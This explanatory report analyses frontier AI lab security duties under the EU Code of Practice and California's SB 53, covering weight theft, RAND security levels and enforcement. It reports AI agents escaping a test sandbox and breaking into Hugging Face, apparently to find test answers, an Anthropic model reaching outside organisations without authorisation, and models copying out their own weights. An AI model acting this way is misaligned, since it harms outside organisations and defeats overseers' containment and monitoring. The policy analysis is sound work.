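# Frontier AI lab security commitments under the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

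## What AI companies promise about security, and which laws apply

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading ones publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Part of each framework covers security, including measures to stop outsiders and the company's own staff from stealing the model. These promises were voluntary at first. In 2025 they came under two legal instruments, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

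### What a thief gets

A trained model consists mostly of weights ("model parameters" in the Code), the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

The research organisation RAND (2024) explained why weights matter more to a thief than anything else a developer holds. Rebuilding a leading model takes training data, algorithmic know-how and enormous computing power; RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights skips all of that and needs only the model's architecture, which an attacker might work out from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

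A thief can also avoid the company's safeguards. A company that offers its model over the internet can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's machines. Refusals trained into the model offer little more protection, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it. The company also can't take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

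Hobbyists, criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees and states might all try to steal a model's weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to do it. These range from mundane methods, such as exploiting unpatched software or paying a bribe, to ones beyond most attackers, such as an armed break-in. The experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do and about the danger from insiders, but much less about what states can do. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public record is a poor guide to states' abilities. The ranking of attackers may also be changing. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an Institute for Progress essay by the RAND report's lead author, includes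 among the threats adversaries with fewer resources whom AI models will make more capable.

### The RAND security levels

RAND turned this range of attackers into a five-level scale, which companies now use when they write about weight security. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker a system should stop.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
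| SL2 | Professional hackers who make an opportunistic, moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they put first |

The measures quickly become expensive. At SL3, staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder, and the company keeps two independent layers of defence. SL4 calls for four layers and for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 calls for eight layers and, except in production use, for keeping the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and thought that companies would probably need help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026)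 is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for AI data centres.

A company that cites one of these levels is referring to lists of measures that RAND offered as information for security teams. RAND said the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Because of this disagreement, a claim to have reached SL4 is hard to check, even for a specialist with full access.

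The scale is also limited to the theft of weights. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed a parallel scale for the methods and design knowledge behind a model, which are harder to guard than weights because someone can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

### How companies tie security to capability

Higher levels of protection slow research and are very expensive, so companies do not promise them for every model. In a typical framework, a company names a dangerous capability, describes how it will test for that capability, and specifies what protection should be in place once a model has it.

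Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a clear example. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, sets out "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company did nothing. Evaluations are supposed to raise an alert before a model gets there. For each level the company recommends a degree of security based on RAND's scale:

- For models that give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with cyberattacks or with large-scale manipulation, it recommends "Security level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with additions against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response.
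- For models that have substantially accelerated AI development, it recommends level 3.
- For models that can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost, it recommends level 4.

The company's reasons are debatable. It accepts that states might want a model very good at cyberattacks, but it stays at 2+, a level not designed to stop states, because it expects defenders to adapt and thinks stronger security would sacrifice too much innovation. On weapons, it argues that the people the model would help most are unlikely to have the skill to steal it. This argument does not obviously cover theft by someone more skilled who then publishes the weights.

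Google DeepMind can also depart from the recommendations. It will treat the risk as acceptable if security reaches the recommended level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One ground for that assessment is that its security matches what others apply to similar models, so the clause lets Google protect its weights badly if the whole industry does. The company has also adopted RAND's goals without RAND's lists of measures, so an outsider cannot assess its security just by checking each measure.

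Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has a table that lists what Anthropic will do in one column and what it thinks the industry should do in another. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, the industry column recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, while the company column promises protections at least as strong as those Anthropic already has. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry column unilaterally, because the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework, so a company's best-known statement of its promises may not be the one it wrote for the law.

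### Weight security and containment

"Security" in these documents can mean weight security or containment. Weight security protects a model's weights against theft, unauthorised access and tampering, usually by a person who wants the model. Containment keeps a model inside the computing environment where somebody is running or testing it, to guard against risks from the model's own behaviour.

Weight security and containment can fail separately. An employee who copies the weights to a private drive breaches weight security without the model doing anything. Containment fails if a model finds a password during a test and uses it to reach an outside server, even if its weights stay in place. Both fail if a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. Google DeepMind says its security measures are partly meant to protect against this, but concedes that RAND's framework was not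 specifically designed for it.

Both laws treat model security and loss of control separately. The EU's AI Act makes the cyber and physical security of the model a distinct duty, while the Code lists loss of control among the risks that a company must always assess. SB 53 has one item on securing "unreleased model weights" against modification or transfer, and another on risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A breach of containment may therefore not involve a company's duties on weight security, even if the press calls it a security failure.

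### The EU Code: status, coverage and signatories

The AI Act is binding law, and the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (2025), explained that this currently means models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were in that class by mid-2025. The threshold does not depend on revenue, so a small company whose model exceeds it falls under the same rules.

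Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties apply to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission starts enforcing them a year later. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

A company that signs the Code can show compliance with the Act by adhering to it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), this means less administrative work and more legal certainty than proving compliance some other way. CSET called this a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. The Commission more modestly calls the Code an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

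Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and noted that new signatures can take time to appear. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, was still not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The number of signatures is a poor guide to security, because the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

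### SB 53: status and coverage

SB 53 is a statute, so it applies without companies having to sign anything. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

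Under SB 53, a developer's duties depend on the computing power used to train its models and on its revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the EU's systemic-risk rules cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but SB 53 does not. Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a frontier developer and has some duties to publish information and report incidents. Only a large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a framework and follow it. A laboratory within a large group, such as Google DeepMind, meets the revenue threshold through its parent company.

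According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, legislators responded to opponents' concerns during the bill's passage by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A well-funded start-up with little revenue can therefore train a frontier model without having to give the state a written account of how it protects the model's weights. The threshold may change again, since California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

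### Two sources for the standard

The Code and SB 53 differ most in where the standard of protection comes from. The Code requires adequate protection, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can judge for itself whether a company provides it. SB 53 sets no level of protection, but it requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, presented this as turning voluntary commitments into law. According to the release, companies make their EU disclosures privately to an agency, while their California disclosures are less detailed but public.

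The Code also depends partly on what companies chose to write. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the Code's safety and security measures with companies' public documents, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. These passages are evidence of what companies had put on paper, but they don't establish that the companies did it. Signatories also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though they must do so in advance.

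The difference still matters in practice. If a developer promises SL2 for a model that a foreign state would badly want, and delivers SL2, then on the face of the act California would have no grounds for complaint, but the AI Office could still find the protection inadequate. A second developer that promises SL4 for a similar model and delivers SL3 would be in breach of SB 53, even though its weights are safer than the first developer's.

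## What the EU Code requires and how it is enforced

Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

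Article 55 does not define "adequate". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies the detail for companies that sign it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the expert groups that wrote the Code, and the sixth of the ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter covers security. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a company that does everything in the chapter could in principle still be in breach.

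### What Commitment 6 protects

Under Commitment 6, a company promises enough protection to keep the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level. It must justify its own criteria for "acceptable" and leave a safety margin in case its defences fail.

The commitment covers a model from development until the company either publishes the weights for anyone to download or securely deletes them. Retired models still stored on the company's servers therefore need protection too.

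A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it. As downloadable models improve, more of a company's older models become exempt. The drafters did not explain how to compare two models, so a developer might claim the exemption for a model that is weaker than a downloadable one at most tasks but stronger at virology. The AI Office would have good grounds to reject that claim, because signatories accept that they must interpret every measure in light of the chapter's aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

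### Which attackers a company must plan for

Measure 6.1 obliges each company to write a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to take account of what the company's models can do now and what the company expects them to do later. It must include at least:

- **Outside attackers other than states.** The Code describes a team comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.
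- **Insiders.** These range from senior managers and disgruntled employees to industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. The definition also covers AI models that copy their own weights out.
- **Any other attackers the company expects.**

The outside team and the insiders closely resemble the attackers that define SL3 on RAND's scale. The Code therefore requires companies to plan for attackers of at least roughly SL3 capability, but it does not make any RAND level compulsory. It cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that companies can compare their own measures with.

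It is less clear whether a company must defend its models against states. The Code never names states as attackers, and an intelligence service can spend far more than €1 million. But a state can be one of the "other expected threat actors", so a company must include in its security goal any state that it expects, or plainly should expect, to target its models. As its models become more capable, the company will find it harder to claim that no state is interested.

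If Google's Security Goal follows Google DeepMind's public framework and does not cover state attackers for models that are very good at cyberattacks, officials could ask why, since the company accepts that states might want such a model.

Companies have a reason to leave states out of the goals they set, because they must then meet those goals. Given RAND's doubts about stopping the most capable states, a company that names them may be promising something it can't deliver.

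### How a company meets its goal

Measure 6.2 obliges a company to take security measures that meet its Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix has five groups of objectives and pairs each objective with specific safeguards. One example from each group:

| Group | Objective | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders off the network | Multi-factor authentication, with guest networks separate from the work network |
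| Unreleased weights | Account for every stored copy | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Interfaces to the weights | Allow only necessary access | Explicit authorisation of people and software, with a fresh check at least every six months |
| Insider threats | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines |
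| Assurance | Find gaps in network and physical access controls | Frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own defences |

Many of the safeguards are ordinary office security, such as email filtering and regular software updates. The safeguards for model weights are more demanding. For example, a company should encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. While a model is running, the company should protect the weights inside trusted hardware "as appropriate".

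A company may replace any of these safeguards with another, but it must still achieve the same objective. For instance, it could do without the security chip if it had another way to stop unauthorised people from reading stored weights.

A company may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. This is sensible, since a half-trained model may be worth little to a thief. The Code has no timetable for phasing them in. Each company's own framework describes, at a high level, the security it would need at each tier of risk.

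Companies also have some say over whether outsiders review their security. The appendix requires regular independent security reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate, and it does not say who decides that. A company with a large security team will presumably conclude that its own expertise is adequate.

Words like "appropriate" and "adequate" give companies less freedom than they might seem to. Samwald and colleagues defined "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and signatories accept that this will often mean at least the state of the art. The AI Office can therefore challenge the substance of a company's choices, but it needs the time and expertise to show that they were wrong.

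### What the AI Office and the public get to see

A company must give the AI Office its full framework, without redactions, within five business days of approving it. It also has to submit a Model Report by the time it releases a model. This report contains:

- the Security Goal
- every security measure in place
- an explanation of how those measures meet the goal, including how far they match standards or guidance such as RAND's
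- a justification for each safeguard the company has replaced
- any available reports from outside security reviews

The company may redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The company must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

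Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A company has five days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights or a model copying out its own weights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

At least once a year after releasing a model, a company must also assess whether it has followed its own framework and record any failures, with reasons. This assessment could be the most useful document for a regulator, but the duty to notify the AI Office covers only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for it.

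The public gets much less information, because a company publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may also remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full list of defences would help a thief. But a company could leave its Security Goal out of the summary, and outsiders could not then tell whether it plans to defend against state attackers.

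### Powers, fines and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office can now demand documents and evaluate models itself.

The Commission can also take a model off the market. On 11 September, after a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen called a recall the Act's most severe measure and thought it was new for the Commission to mention it publicly in connection with specific incidents.

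The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The €15 million figure is higher only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

The AI Office has few people to do all this. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). They have to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as security, so the AI Office will probably have to rely heavily on what companies report about themselves.

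In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, aiming to have it running by 2027. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a good deal for security because a company's own engineers are the people most likely to know that a documented safeguard is not actually in place.

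### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, writing as a lawyer who represents AI companies, described them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Mätzler found supervision before August very cooperative and thought the AI Office now expected companies to have prepared already.

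Virkkunen confirmed the requests to the news site Euractiv but did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to Nemko Digital's summary of Euractiv's reporting, the Commission asked for evidence of how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model and how they protect the physical infrastructure. It also asked about outside evaluators' access to models, what companies did with the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how companies monitor a model's use after release. Some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

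The questions about theft closely match Commitment 6, but the AI Office also asked about containment. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act, that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews story, the AI Office had sent the companies requests for information after finding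 the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Members of the Scientific Panel told Virkkunen that leading labs were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. It is unclear whether this was a second round of requests or the August one.

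In the latest news, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

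If the cases open, Commitment 6 may play only a small part in them. It concerns release, access and theft, and none of these accounts suggests that a model's weights left either company's systems. Even the sandboxes in Appendix 4 are meant to stop a model from copying itself out. The chapter's provisions on loss of control and serious incidents fit the events better, and Bloomberg's sources spoke of a possible failure of risk assessment.

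### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Commission first has to show that the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption protects the companies. In comments to Euronews that Bot Mutiny quoted, he said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes by accident.

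A Commission official, who spoke to Euronews anonymously, agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The virus comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and harm to European customers doesn't establish either. The limit on real-world testing might help the Commission more, since an agent loose on the internet is outside the laboratory. But the limit seems meant for planned trials, and nobody planned these incidents.

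The Commission would have a stronger case if the models were already on sale in the EU, because the lawyers' argument assumes that the tests came before release there. Stan reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. In September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. The Code's definition of a model generally includes its most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards, so a test version of a model already on the market could count as the same model. However, a voluntary code can't extend the reach of the Act.

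As signatories of the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic accept that they should manage risks during development too, and they promise to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. It would be awkward for either company to argue that the AI Office has no say over its tests, but the Commission can fine them only under the Act. OpenAI did file a serious incident report, though *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests the Act might not have required it. The Code doesn't treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so filing it doesn't settle whether the Act required it.

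The dispute matters for theft as well as for escapes. A company's most capable model may spend months in training and testing before release, and a thief who took it then would have a model that nobody could buy. If Scannell's reading is right, the duty of adequate cybersecurity probably does not apply to that model until its release. A signatory would still have promised to protect the weights before then, but the Commission could not fine it for failing to do so.

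## What SB 53 requires and how it was tested in 2026

The AI Act may not apply to a model before its release, but SB 53 clearly does, because a large frontier developer's framework must cover internal use and unreleased weights.

### What the framework must contain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects on which a large frontier developer must describe its approach. They include how it defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. The seventh is cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

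The act has no further rules on how to protect weights. It lists no safeguards and, unlike the Code, doesn't name the attackers a developer must plan for. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, but the act doesn't require RAND's scale or any other security standard.

The item covers only "unreleased" weights, a term the act does not define. Because the act uses "deploy" for making a model available to customers, "unreleased" most likely describes any weights the company has not given out, including those of a model it already sells over the internet. If the term instead meant "not yet deployed", a company could drop a model from this part of its framework on launch day, even though the weights would still be just as valuable to a thief.

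The item is also limited to modification and transfer. An employee who secretly runs an unguarded model on the company's own servers may do neither. The Code's commitment is broader because it extends to unauthorised access.

The security item has legal force because a large frontier developer must "comply with" its framework as well as publish it. A developer that promises to encrypt every stored copy of its weights but leaves some unencrypted has broken California law, even if nobody steals anything. A violation is much harder for the state to prove if the developer promised only "appropriate" protection.

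When a large frontier developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The act sets no minimum length for these summaries, so a company could cover security in one sentence. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

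### Changing the framework and talking about it

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The act does not define "material", set a test for the justification, or require advance notice. A developer that had promised SL3 could lower its promise to SL2 on 1 March, publish the change on 30 March with the explanation that its competitors do no more, and apparently comply in full. It is unclear which version would bind the company between those dates, while its website still showed the old promise.

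The act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. In addition, large frontier developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a security chief who wrongly announces that all weights are encrypted would probably be covered by this exception after relying on a competent internal audit, but would have more trouble showing that the statement was reasonable without having checked.

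The good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that sincerely misreads its own framework, and so fails to follow it, cannot use the exception to defend that failure, though the court could consider its sincerity when setting the penalty.

### How the state could find out

Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They don't have to send that text to the state, so California's Attorney General would have to seek it out, whereas the AI Office automatically receives a signatory's full framework.

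The state may therefore depend heavily on employees. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

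A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include engineers who guard model weights, but perhaps not a researcher who happens to notice that a colleague has copied some. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The act leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else, so "illusion" is too strong. But the new protection covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, not reports to journalists.

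### Penalties

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or send a document the act requires
- makes a forbidden false or misleading statement
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so customers, competitors and campaign groups that spot a broken promise can do no more than complain.

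The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers. They must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53 itself sets no fine for those that don't.

For the largest companies, $1 million is not much money. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million under the AI Act. The gap might be smaller in practice, because the California figure is per violation and SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a company left weights unencrypted on 40 servers for three months, the Attorney General might argue for 40 violations and the company for one. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties and gives the state no power to order a company to improve its security or take a model off the market.

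### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a violation of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 10 February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its newest coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group alleged that OpenAI's own framework required certain safeguards for such a model and that the company had released it without them.

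OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply because the model could not act on its own over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 and other laws on frontier AI safety.

The two sides disagreed about what a company's promise meant, and SB 53 does not settle who decides. In a lawsuit, a judge would decide, and might well give weight to how outsiders would read the words, since the point of publishing a framework is to let others rely on it. But the company wrote the text, knows what it meant, and can rewrite any awkward sentence for the future.

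The Attorney General does not appear to have taken any public action over the accusation, and the Midas Project has no right to sue for the penalty. The lack of public action is weak evidence that OpenAI was right, since the Attorney General may have had other priorities in the law's first weeks.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports, so the public may never learn which company had which incident.

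The definition of "critical safety incident" is narrow, partly because it relies on the term "catastrophic risk." The act defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

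Under SB 53, a company must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, or if the catastrophic harm described above follows. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the company could lose a model worth many billions of dollars and owe California no report, because the theft involved no action by the model itself. Once somebody had used the stolen copy to hurt people, a report within 15 days would be of little use. The Code requires a company to report the theft itself within five days.

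The act's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include access to weights that leads to property damage or loss. This definition only helps determine which employees have protection, and doesn't create a duty to report.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

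Hugging Face found that the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. It told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so it did not keep the matter from officials altogether. But the state said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, noted. The four kinds of critical safety incident show why:

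| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury | No known theft of weights and no known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no sign of damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injuries |
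| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Debatable |

The last kind of incident does not require anyone to come to harm, so it was the state's best chance of getting a report. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exclude OpenAI's type of evaluation, but that is not obvious from the text, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and the exclusion concerns tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. A stronger reason for not reporting is that breaking out of a test environment need not involve deception. An official would also have to decide whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and hundreds of agents attacking another company without permission looks like fairly good evidence that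 it did.

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that the work was not finished. By September, he was saying that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, Pho reported. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

A company may have broken the law even if it didn't have to file a report. If OpenAI promised in its framework to keep dangerous models contained and monitored during tests, and didn't, it could have breached its duty to comply with that framework, whether or not anyone was hurt.

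### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming to have secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own internal policies.

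The complaint alleges other such incidents besides the break-in. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reported from the complaint. The figures don't show how serious the other incidents were, and the count depends heavily on what the company treats as losing control. Withholding incidents from the public would not necessarily violate SB 53, which does not require companies to publicly disclose even critical safety incidents. But OpenAI could have violated the act if its statements about its incidents or safeguards were materially misleading.

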